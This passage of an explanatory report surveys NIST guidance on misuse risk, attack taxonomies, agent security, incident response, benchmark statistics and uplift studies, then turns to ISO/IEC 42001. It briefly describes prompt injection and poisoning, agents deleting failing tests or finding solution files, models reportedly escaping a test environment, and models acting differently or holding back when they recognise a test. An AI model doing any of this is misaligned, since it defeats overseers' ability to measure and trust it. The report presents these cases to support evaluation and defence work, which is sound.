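NIST also limited the profile to risks for which there was evidence in mid-2024 and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. As a result, none of the 12 risks covers a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend.

### Misuse of powerful models (AI 800-1, second draft, January 2025)

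The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) covers the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. The institute, which became CAISI later in 2025, wrote it mainly for the companies that first develop such models. The institute defines a dual-use foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across many subjects, and performs well, or could easily be changed to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health.

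That definition includes models that could escape human control through deception. The guidelines do not address that risk, though, because they cover only deliberate misuse by people, and a footnote excludes accidental harm to public safety.

The institute sets seven objectives, in this order:

1. Identify potential misuse risk.
2. Plan to manage it.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.
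4. Measure the misuse risk of each deployment.
5. Mitigate that risk before deployment.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse.
7. Disclose how the organisation manages misuse risk.

Each objective breaks down into practices, and each practice ends with a list of records that could show whether the developer followed it. These lists may be the most useful part for outsiders, because an evaluator or large customer can ask for the records.

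NIST advises developers to assess misuse risk before training a model. The developer first forecasts what the model will be able to do by looking at similar models already in use, which NIST calls proxy models. It then writes threat profiles, which describe who might misuse the model, what chain of tasks they would have to complete, where the model would help, and what harm could follow. The developer estimates the likelihood and impact of each threat and decides which safeguards each dangerous capability would require.

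NIST sets a separate objective for model theft because safeguards are of little use if a thief can remove them. If a model's safety depends on secrecy, NIST recommends that the company develop it only once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. If that risk rises, the company should adjust or halt development until the risk is under control. Precautions against dishonest staff include limiting who can reach the model's weights and requiring two people for access.

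The next step is to test what the model can do and try to break its safeguards. The developer then estimates the remaining risk and, if it cannot manage that risk adequately, considers changing or delaying the release. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety between this estimate and the risk the model may pose in the real world, with a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain. An outside team might spend three weeks failing to get past a model's safeguards, but after release thousands of people can try for as long as the model is available, and they can share what works.

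An appendix table also includes a row headed "Stop developing a model if it presents significant misuse risk", but the text beside it is milder. The institute writes that if other practical safeguards are not enough, it "may be appropriate" to change the development plan, if necessary by delaying the model.

After release, the developer watches for misuse, for instance with automated scans that pass suspicious cases to a human reviewer. It decides in advance who will respond to an incident and, for riskier models, considers running drills. It also gives employees and the public ways to report problems, promises not to sue or ban researchers who test the model in good faith, and pays bounties for flaws they find. It publishes regular transparency reports and shares verified cases of misuse with incident databases and other developers.

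Many of these steps depend on the developer still controlling the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot take them back and has little way of knowing how people use them. NIST therefore suggests that developers consider offering a model through an online service to learn about its effects before making the weights public.

Throughout its guidelines, NIST asks about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what attackers could do without it. If an ordinary search engine would give a would-be poisoner the same help, releasing the model makes little difference. This comparison has a weakness when the baseline includes other AI models. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the best model already available. After ten releases, the chance has risen by ten points, although each model added only one, and the guidelines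 set no limit on the total.

#### What changed after the first draft

More than 70 experts commented on the first draft of NIST's misuse guidelines, according to *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, objected that nobody yet knew how to measure some misuse risks. It wanted NIST to provide technical guidance where that existed and label the remaining practices "aspirational". NIST did not adopt the label in the second draft, but it added an appendix on ways to measure misuse risk and acknowledged in a footnote that the science may not yet allow developers to achieve every objective fully.

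SIIA also complained that the first draft treated all dual-use models alike. NIST lists several relevant changes, including adjustments for developers of open models and more emphasis on marginal risk. It also added advice for other companies in the supply chain, such as cloud providers and app stores. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

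Two further appendices cover misuse risks, one for cyberattacks and the other for chemical and biological weapons. The weapons appendix suggests that developers test what a model can do and that government agencies supply information about who might misuse it. Companies rarely have that information, and much of it is secret.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a mechanism to report incidents and for attention to networks of agents, in which misuse of one system can spread to others. But the second draft leaves each developer to decide which incidents to report and whom to tell, and NIST's list of changes does not mention networks of agents. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) was more positive and welcomed the guidance for the wider supply chain.

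NIST has not finalized AI 800-1, as far as its public record shows. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the consultation, *Updated guidelines on managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models*, lists no final version. NIST's project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on 20 October 2026, still lists it as "Draft NIST AI 800-1". The draft relied partly on an executive order by President Biden, which his successor revoked five days after the draft came out. It remains NIST's most detailed guidance on misuse, but it has not changed in almost two years.

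### A vocabulary of attacks (final 2025, new draft November 2026)

People also attack AI systems themselves. NIST (2025) classifies those attacks in its final report on adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2e2025, which covers both predictive systems, such as spam filters, and generative ones. The main categories are these:

- **Evasion:** the attacker alters an input so that a working model misreads it. Stickers on a stop sign are an example.
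- **Data poisoning:** the attacker tampers with the data from which a model learns.
- **Privacy attacks:** the attacker uses a model to work out what was in its training data, or to learn details of the model that its owner keeps secret.
- **Abuse:** the attacker turns a generative model to a purpose its developer did not intend.

NIST also sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This matters because attackers with the same goal can call for different defences. For example, two people may both want to get junk mail past a spam filter. One can slip messages into the filter's training data, so the defender needs to check where that data comes from. The other can only send messages and see which ones arrive, so the defender needs to test the filter on altered messages and perhaps limit how often each sender can try.

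The report defines terms and surveys defences, so it contains no requirements to comply with. It is useful because a buyer and a supplier can use its definitions to agree on what terms such as "poisoning" mean in a contract.

In November 2026 NIST published a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102e2026, which focuses on agents. An agent that reads emails, searches the web and runs programs gives attackers more targets than a chatbot does. In one category of attack, indirect prompt injection, attackers hide instructions in material the system is likely to retrieve. A chatbot that follows these instructions may give a misleading answer, while an agent may send a file or make a payment.

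NIST (2026) announced a draft whose main addition is a separate index of attacks on agents, so that other documents can refer to each one precisely. The draft also covers ways to prevent these attacks and limit their consequences. NIST lists one co-author from the UK AI Security Institute and another from the voice AI company ElevenLabs.

### The Cyber AI Profile and the control overlays (both unfinished)

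Two NIST projects go beyond naming attacks and advise companies' security staff on what to do. Both build on NIST's older computer security guidance. The first, the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Many organisations already use that framework, which is separate from the AI RMF.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) divides AI cybersecurity into three areas called Secure, Defend and Thwart. Under Secure, an electricity company, for example, would protect the AI system that balances the load on its grid, a use that Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* cites from the draft. Under Defend, it would use AI to spot intruders in its network. Under Thwart, which applies even to companies that have no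 AI of their own, it would prepare for intruders who use AI.

Megas and colleagues published this text in December 2025 as a preliminary draft, which comes before the usual initial public draft. NIST planned to release the fuller draft in 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May, but its project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

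The second project starts from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay is a selection of these controls adjusted to one kind of system. For example, the catalogue has controls on who may open sensitive files. An overlay for AI developers could apply them to model weights and specify who in the company needs access.

NIST plans overlays for five cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as a language model assistant
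- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- security for AI developers

The overlays focus on protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they will not cover every kind of harm. They could still matter more in practice than most of NIST's AI documents, because federal agencies already have to choose their security controls from SP 800-53 and an overlay would fit into that work. NIST also plans to draw on AI 800-1, so the stalled draft keeps some influence.

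So far, NIST has published only a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive AI, in January 2026. It had not released a draft of any complete overlay when it renamed the project in October. Neither of the two overlays on agents, where organisations probably need help most, has an outline yet.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative (February 2026)

In January 2026 CAISI asked the public how to secure agents. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* describes three sources of risk. An agent may read malicious content, as in indirect prompt injection. Its model may be insecure, for instance because someone poisoned the training data. The agent may also do damage without any attacker, because it pursues the wrong objective or finds a loophole in its instructions. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might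 delete the tests.

NIST's earlier documents on particular dangers did not cover that third source of risk, unintended behaviour. The Generative AI Profile left out speculative risks, and the AI Safety Institute left accidents out of AI 800-1. CAISI included unintended behaviour as a security problem, on the grounds that a model nobody has tampered with can still threaten systems and data. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, CAISI's request covered only agents that make lasting changes outside themselves, and CAISI did not want comments on people using agents for cyberattacks.

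CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February. The reference site ai-era.pages.dev's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* lists three strands:

- **Standards:** helping industry to develop standards for agents.
- **Research and guidelines:** studying agents and writing voluntary guidance on them.
- **Engagement:** consulting companies and others with an interest in the results.

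On the first strand, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains that the initiative supports open protocols and industry-led technical standards, so that agents from different companies can work together securely. NIST organises and encourages this work, and companies write much of the material. They know the technology best, but they also have reasons to prefer standards that suit their own products.

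The results so far are mostly consultations, and none is yet a standard that a company could adopt. CAISI scheduled online listening sessions for April 2026 on barriers to using AI in finance, health care and education. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity for agents and invited comments until 2 April. The paper may lead to a demonstration of how existing methods for managing logins and permissions could work for agents.

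Identity is a sensible place to begin. If an agent booking a train ticket has the user's bank password, a mistake or an attack could empty the account. It would be better to let the agent pay only one railway company, up to £100, and to record who granted that permission and when. The railway also needs to distinguish this agent from a criminal's bot. Most current systems try to block all automated visitors, as the Better Identity Coalition pointed out in comments summarised by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

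According to the same summary, the Cybersecurity Coalition's response to the January request urged NIST to build on existing security standards and concentrate on what is new about agents. The coalition also wanted people to be able to review agents' actions and intervene. That will be difficult at the speed the coalition describes. A person can approve a payment but can't check thousands of small actions an hour, so organisations will have to decide in advance which actions need approval.

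Outside the initiative, NIST has published some guidance on agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) reports that in October NIST and two US security agencies set out ten voluntary practices for managing incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The practices are particularly for agents that developers have not yet released or that run with reduced safeguards.

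### Incidents (IR 8621, final, November 2026)

In 2024, NIST named incident disclosure as one of four priorities for the Generative AI Profile, along with governance, testing before release, and tracing where content comes from. It held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026 and published the final report, IR 8621, on 2 November. The report records participants' views, so its final status does not mean that NIST has settled on a procedure for organisations to follow.

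The report covers current practice, existing guidelines, gaps in preparation and response, and who is responsible for what. NIST's proposed follow-up work gives a fair idea of the gaps. NIST intends to update its cybersecurity incident guidelines, including SP 800-61, and to explore new resources to help model developers prepare. Further work will cover monitoring and collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying how developers, deployers and users should coordinate.

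SP 800-61 needs updating because an AI incident may not involve an intruder. After an ordinary break-in, security staff can shut the attacker out and restore the system from a clean backup. If a model causes harm because of something it learned in training, there is nobody to shut out, and an earlier version of the model may have the same flaw.

An example shows the other gaps. Suppose a bank uses an agent to update customer records, and the agent deletes 3,000 of them. The bank has logs of the deletions, the company that built the agent has the instructions it gave the model, and the model's developer may have a record of the model's output. Without all three, investigators may be unable to tell whether an attacker planted an instruction, the agent's builder made a mistake, or the model itself was at fault. If it was the model, other users of the model are at risk too, but the bank has no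 obvious way to warn them and may not want the publicity.

NIST leaves the division of these duties to future work. In the meantime, the bank would do well to specify in its contracts who keeps which logs, for how long, and who must tell whom when something goes wrong.

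## How does NIST say AI models should be tested?

NIST's advice on managing risk assumes that organisations can measure it. The AI RMF's Measure function calls for developers to show that the risk left after their precautions is within their tolerance, and AI 800-1 calls for them to estimate the misuse risk of each release. A developer that relies on a poor test can follow all this advice and still release a dangerous model or shelve a harmless one.

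A common fault in tests is that they measure something other than what people think they do. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. NIST points out that people often say a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark only measured how accurately it answered maths problems. A model trained on similar problems may score well with little reasoning. A test has construct validity if it measures the concept its users have in mind.

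In 2026 NIST published guidance on running benchmarks, analyzing their scores statistically, and measuring how much a model helps people. Only the report on statistical analysis is final.

### Running a benchmark (AI 800-2, draft, January 2026)

AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software, often another language model, scores the answers. CAISI wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at developers, companies that deploy models and outside evaluators. NIST says automated tests suit organisations that are short of time, expertise or money, but accepts that such tests cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

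The work has three stages. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about medicines.

In the first stage, the pharmacy defines its goal and chooses benchmarks to match. It has to decide whether to measure the quality of the chatbot's typical answers or of its worst ones. NIST counts measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice and notes that it may suit high-stakes decisions. A benchmark of questions from a pharmacists' exam would test the chatbot's knowledge, but customers word their questions differently. The pharmacy also has to consider contamination, the possibility that the model may have seen the benchmark's questions in training.

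In the second stage, the pharmacy designs a protocol, runs the test and looks for bugs. The protocol fixes the prompts, the model's settings, the number of attempts at each question and the scoring. NIST gives four principles for designing it:

- **Comparability:** the results allow a fair comparison between models.
- **External validity:** the test resembles real use.
- **Cost control:** the test is worth the money and staff time.
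- **Performance optimisation:** the evaluator adjusts prompts and settings until the model does as well as the goal requires.

These principles can conflict. If the pharmacy tunes the prompt separately for each model, it learns what each one can do, but part of any difference in their results may come from the tuning.

The third stage is analysis and reporting. The pharmacy calculates how uncertain its scores are, shares the details of the test and limits its claims to what the test supports. NIST suggests reporting results for individual questions as well as totals, and lists releasing transcripts as another emerging practice. If the chatbot correctly answered 94% of 500 exam questions, the pharmacy could report that result but could not claim on that evidence that the chatbot gives safe advice.

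Comments on the draft of AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and a group of government AI institutes that built on the document in July 2026 still linked to the draft.

### Two objections: unreliable agents and missing harms

CAISI said in advance that it did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2. It has not publicly answered the two detailed criticisms below, which their authors published themselves.

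First, accuracy is not enough to show how reliable an agent is. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an average score can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails at random. Two agents could each succeed 70% of the time on 100 tasks. If one always completes the same 70 tasks, its owner can give the other 30 to a person. If the other has a 70% chance on every task, it will complete any given task five times in a row only about 17% of the time, and its owner can't tell in advance which attempts will fail.

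The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. They measured four aspects of reliability:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent does the same thing each time.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with rephrased instructions and technical faults.
- **Predictability:** whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety:** how much harm its failures do.

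Agents often handled technical faults well but performed poorly when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. Most could not distinguish tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but a combined measure of the first three aspects barely improved.

The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they used few benchmarks. The newest models they tested are about a year old, which is a long time for agents, so the results reveal little about how reliable today's agents are. But the argument for measuring reliability separately doesn't depend on those results. The Princeton University researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. In the draft, NIST treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, although it notes that many of the practices also apply to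 testing robustness.

The researchers also found mistakes in the answer key of one customer service benchmark, which more runs would not fix. These mistakes could make an agent that was confident and right look overconfident. When the researchers removed the known errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

The second objection is that an evaluator can follow AI 800-2 carefully and never look for discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups made this argument in NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA had tried out the draft by testing whether several language models showed racial bias when recommending homes to buyers. It concluded that the most important decisions come in the first stage, when the evaluator chooses what to measure.

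The groups asked NIST to include two tests for systems used in fields such as housing, lending and employment. A test for disparate treatment checks whether the system treats people differently because of a legally protected characteristic. An evaluator could give a model two identical requests for a three-bedroom home, change only the buyer's race, and compare the neighbourhoods it suggests. A test for disparate impact checks whether results are worse for one group even when the system never considers the characteristic directly.

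In NFHA's trial, staff who read the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The evaluation also relied on another company's model as judge and would stop working if that company withdrew it. The groups therefore wanted human review alongside benchmarks, and monitoring after release.

NIST cannot do everything proposed in the letter, because a voluntary guide cannot make post-deployment monitoring mandatory. But comparing paired requests is easy to automate, so it would fit in AI 800-2 without changing the document's scope.

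### What a score can show (AI 800-3, final, February 2026)

A 70% score on a benchmark can measure either how well a model does on those exact items or how well it would do on all the similar items the benchmark's makers might have included. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

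The best estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are often about the same, but their uncertainty differs. The only uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes from the model's inconsistency, since it may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Estimates of generalized accuracy are also uncertain because they depend on which questions happened to be chosen for the benchmark.

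#### A worked example

In a hypothetical benchmark of 200 questions, a model has a 90% chance of answering each of the first 100 correctly and a 50% chance on each of the rest. The evaluator asks every question five times. The model's expected score is 70%.

The standard error measures how far a score typically strays from the true value by chance. Its size depends on four quantities:

- n is the number of questions, here 200.
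- k is the number of attempts at each question, here 5.
- W is the variance within questions, which reflects the model's inconsistency. For a question with a chance p of a correct answer, it is p(1 − p). The average here is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.17.
- B is the variance between questions, which reflects how much their difficulty differs. Each p is 0.2 away from the average of 0.7, so B = 0.2² = 0.04.

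If the evaluator cares only about these 200 questions, B plays no part:

Standard error = √(W / nk) = √(0.17 / 1,000) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

If the questions are a random sample from a much larger set, B matters too:

Standard error = √((B + W/k) / n) = √((0.04 + 0.034) / 200) = 0.019, or 1.9 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. It runs from 67.4% to 72.6% for the fixed questions and from 66.2% to 73.8% for the wider set.

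Evaluators don't know the true chances, but they can estimate the second standard error from their results. They average the five attempts at each question, find the standard deviation of those 200 averages, and divide it by √200.

The formulas also show how best to spend a testing budget. In this table, B and W stay the same as in the example.

| Questions | Attempts at each | Standard error, fixed questions | Standard error, wider set |
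|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 2.9 points | 3.2 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 200 | 100 | 0.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 points | 1.4 points |

The second and fourth rows both need 1,000 answers from the model, but 1,000 different questions give a more precise estimate for the wider set. Repeating the same 200 questions never gets that estimate's standard error below 1.4 points. Measuring consistency, as the Princeton researchers want to do, still requires repeated attempts.

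#### Does one model beat another?

Suppose a rival model scores 74% on the same benchmark, with the same standard errors. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of each score, or 1.8 points for the fixed questions and 2.7 for the wider set. The 95% interval for the rival's lead is then 0.4 to 7.6 points for the fixed questions and −1.3 to 9.3 for the wider set. The rival's developer can say that its model did better on this benchmark, but not yet that it is better at this kind of question. NIST's *New Report* describes pairs like this among the 22 real models in the study, with a significant difference in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

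The second interval may be too wide because both models answered the same questions. If the same questions are hard for both, an unlucky selection lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference between them. An evaluator can account for this by calculating the rival's lead on each question, then the standard error of the average of those 200 leads. That standard error falls back to about 1.8 points if the true lead is the same on every question, but stays closer to 2.7 or even exceeds it if the models have quite different strengths.

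#### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues propose analysing results with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a technique that other fields have used for a long time but AI evaluators rarely do. It estimates the ability of each language model and the difficulty of each question together. A standard version for right-or-wrong answers looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

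Here p is the chance of a correct answer. The left side, called the log-odds, is 0 when p is 50% and about 2.2 when p is 90%. In the worked example, the model's ability would be 1.1, and the difficulty would be −1.1 for easy questions and 1.1 for hard ones. The analysis is "mixed" because it treats the abilities as fixed numbers and the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions.

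The researchers tried this on 22 advanced language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). The mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from the simpler methods, with narrower intervals on GPQA-Diamond. Taking one average and dividing the standard deviation by √n gave valid but wide intervals for generalized accuracy, and needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

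The analysis also found that chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or some of the labels are wrong.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their results varied more across the table questions. This resembles the difference between the two agents in the Princeton objection, so NIST already has a statistical tool that could address part of that criticism.

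The narrower intervals require more assumptions. Analysts commonly assume that question difficulties follow a bell curve, but the worked example would violate that assumption because its questions fall into two clumps. A mixed model provides some ways to check its assumptions, but evaluators have to run those checks.

Whichever method an evaluator uses, generalized accuracy also covers only questions like those in the benchmark, and benchmark makers rarely draw their questions at random from a defined population. A precise estimate of a model's accuracy on graduate science questions is weak evidence of whether the model can help a laboratory run its experiments.

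### Measuring uplift (SP 2400-801, draft, November 2026)

A benchmark measures what a model can do by itself. For judging misuse, a more useful measure is uplift, which is how much further people get with the model than without it. On 24 November 2026 NIST published a first draft of SP 2400-801, on how to evaluate uplift, which is still open for comment.

Uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about releasing and governing advanced models (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026). Many are randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the model and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference in results is probably due to the model.

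The result depends heavily on the study's design, starting with the choice of baseline. If the comparison group has only a search engine, the study measures the total effect of the AI. If the group also has older models, the study measures what the new model adds, which is the marginal risk that matters in AI 800-1.

Researchers also choose whom to recruit, because a model may help beginners a lot and experts hardly at all, or the reverse if only experts can spot its mistakes. They have to decide whether to test the model with its safeguards on, to see what an ordinary user could get from it, or off, to see what someone who had bypassed them could get. For dangerous subjects, researchers need a harmless task that requires similar skills.

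Several problems can make an uplift study misleading:

- People in the comparison group may secretly use an AI model, which makes the uplift look smaller.
- Participants may be bad at using the model, or less persistent than someone with a real motive.
- The harmless task may be easier or harder than the one it stands in for.
- A model may help with one step of a plan while another step remains too difficult, so success on the first says little about the whole.
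- The developer may replace the model before the results come out.

Small samples are another difficulty. Suppose 15 of 50 people complete a task with the model, and 10 of 50 complete it without. The uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 27. A developer could report that the study found no statistically significant uplift, although the data are also compatible with the model more than doubling the success rate. Researchers would need nearly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 30%. That is expensive when the task takes days and the participants are specialists.

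A developer that wants to show its model is safe should therefore say how large an uplift the study could have missed. Before it sees the results, it should also set the largest uplift it would accept.

### NIST's own testing

NIST runs tests as well as writing guidance. Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme studies what happens when people use a system. Mark Przybocki, a NIST official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that "a single number to characterize the level of performance is often insufficient".

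ARIA has three levels of testing. If NIST applied them to the pharmacy's chatbot, model testing would check whether the chatbot answers questions as the supplier claims. In red-teaming, people would try to make it recommend a dangerous dose. In field testing, people would use it in realistic situations, such as asking about a sick child's medicine.

The pilot concentrated on language models and on problems possible in many sectors, including misinformation, harmful content and flawed reasoning. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reported on the pilot in November 2025. NIST combined experts' assessments with testers' feedback in measurement trees, which it calls CoRIx. A tree has detailed scores at the ends of its branches and an overall score at the top, so a reader can trace a bad overall score to its cause. NIST (2025) says the technique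 "holds great promise for future AI evaluations".

Organisations may later be able to adapt the scores to their own risk tolerances, which would make them more relevant to each user but harder to compare. If a chatbot scores 9 out of 10 in model testing, 8 in field testing and 4 in red-teaming, its simple average is 7. A company that gives red-teaming no weight could report 8.5 for the same chatbot. ARIA does not certify products, and scores this flexible would be a poor basis for certification.

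In July 2026 NIST launched another programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that AITE uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. NIST withholds the test data beforehand so developers cannot train models on the questions. The first tests are for large vision language models, which process images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

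Blind data is a good way to address contamination, which evaluators otherwise struggle to rule out because they seldom know everything in a model's training data. But the data has to stay hidden. A developer that can submit many versions of a model and see every score can gradually tune the model to questions the developer has never read. A capable agent might also look for the answers itself. PYMNTS notes that the launch followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

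NIST is also working on a more general testing framework, the TEVV-Athlon (NIST AI 200-2). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST took comments on a draft from 7 August to 6 October 2026.

### The international network's advice (July 2026)

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes the European Union and nine countries, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it changed its focus to the science of evaluation. In July 2026 it published *Best Practice*, which gives guidance for outside evaluators.

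The network built on AI 800-2 and refers readers to it for detail, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent support for NIST's draft. CAISI also hosted the December 2025 meeting where, according to NIST, an early consensus emerged.

The network's guidance covers less than NIST's. It deals with existing benchmarks but not how to interpret the results, and it excludes agents, uplift studies, attempts to break safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave. An evaluator who followed only this guidance would learn mainly what a model can do rather than whether it is safe to release.

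It gives more specific advice on capability elicitation, its name for what NIST calls performance optimisation. Evaluators who adjust prompts until the score rises may end up with prompts that work only on those questions. The network therefore recommends dividing a benchmark into three parts that do not overlap:

- two to five questions for first experiments
- 70–80% of the questions for tuning prompts and settings
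- 20–30% for the final test, which evaluators do not look at while tuning

This prevents a serious mistake, but it makes results from a small benchmark less precise. If the evaluator in the worked example kept only 50 of the 200 questions for the final test, with the same mix of easy and hard ones, the standard error for the wider set would double from 1.9 to 3.8 points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

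The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that models may find answers online, delete tests they cannot pass or come across solution files left in the test environment. It suggests cutting off internet access where the task does not need it and scanning transcripts for cheating. It also advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores, because a company that hosts a model may run it in a compressed form that performs worse. If a language model marks the answers, they should check a sample of its marks against human judgement.

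### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when something in its instructions suggests that it is being tested. Some models say in their written reasoning that they suspect a test, and the network asks evaluators to report such cases and discuss how they affect the results. But a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers have no established way to measure this unspoken awareness.

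Adding more test questions does not reduce this error, because it is systematic. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time otherwise, and that it recognises 80% of the test questions. The evaluator will measure a rate of about 2.8%, with a 95% interval from about 1.8% to 3.8% if there are 1,000 questions. That interval is narrow, but it excludes the 10% rate that real users experience.

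A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort tests of dangerous capabilities. A model that held back would seem less capable than it is, and its developer might then choose weaker safeguards.

Blind data stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested. Realistic tasks, like those in ARIA's field tests, give it fewer clues. Evaluators can also remove obvious signs, such as invented company names, though they cannot be sure they have found everything a model might notice. Monitoring after release avoids the problem by recording how the model behaves with real users, but those users are already exposed to the risk.

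## What does the AI management system standard that BSI publishes require?

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation arranges for someone to decide whether a model's test results are good enough, record the decision, and test again when the model or its users change. These steps are needed because a test only records how a model behaved on one occasion. Unlike the AI RMF, the standard has requirements that an outside auditor can check.

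### BSI published the standard but did not write it

The AI management system standard that BSI publishes is the work of a much larger group, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee SC 42, according to the foreword of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). The cover of ISO/IEC's final draft names ANSI, the American member of ISO, as the secretariat. IEC (2023) gives 18 December 2023 as the publication date. About a month later, in January 2024, a caption in The Independent's *First international guideline on AI safety published by UK standards body* (2024) mistakenly credited BSI with having "drawn up guidance" on handling AI safely.

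As usual, BSI contributed experts and one vote to SC 42's work, and it then published a British edition, BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023. BSI's product page, *ISO/IEC 42001*, credits the "international standards community".

The standard's main clauses are requirements, worded with "shall". An annex lists 11 objectives that organisations might pursue, including safety, fairness, privacy and environmental impact. The headline was therefore also wrong to call the text a guideline on AI safety.

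The standard now has a new name, with no change to its content. CEN approved it as a European standard on 13 March 2026 "without any modification", according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). That obliged standards bodies in 34 countries, including the UK, to adopt it by September 2026, and BSI's edition became BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. BSI (2026) confirms that there are no technical differences and invites customers who already had the old edition and bought the new one by mistake to request a refund. The new name does not make the text a harmonised standard under EU law, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

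All these editions are for sale. The identical Australian one, Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2024), costs A$242.18. Free official previews stop after the first few pages of requirements. But the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which is also identical, is free on the Bureau's website.

### The seven clauses

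The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which form a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. ISO uses the same seven clause headings in its standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001), so a company that already meets one of those can extend its existing procedures.

Clause 4, on context, requires the organisation to work out what its AI systems are for and whether it develops, supplies or only uses them. A note refers readers to NIST's AI RMF for more on these roles. The organisation must also identify the people and bodies with an interest in its work, find out what they require, and choose which of those requirements to address. It must then write down the scope of the management system. Buyers have reason to read the scope carefully, because a company can limit it to one division or product.

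Clause 5, on leadership, requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy, provide money and staff, and assign someone to report to them on how well the system works. The policy must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving. The organization shares the policy with outsiders "as appropriate".

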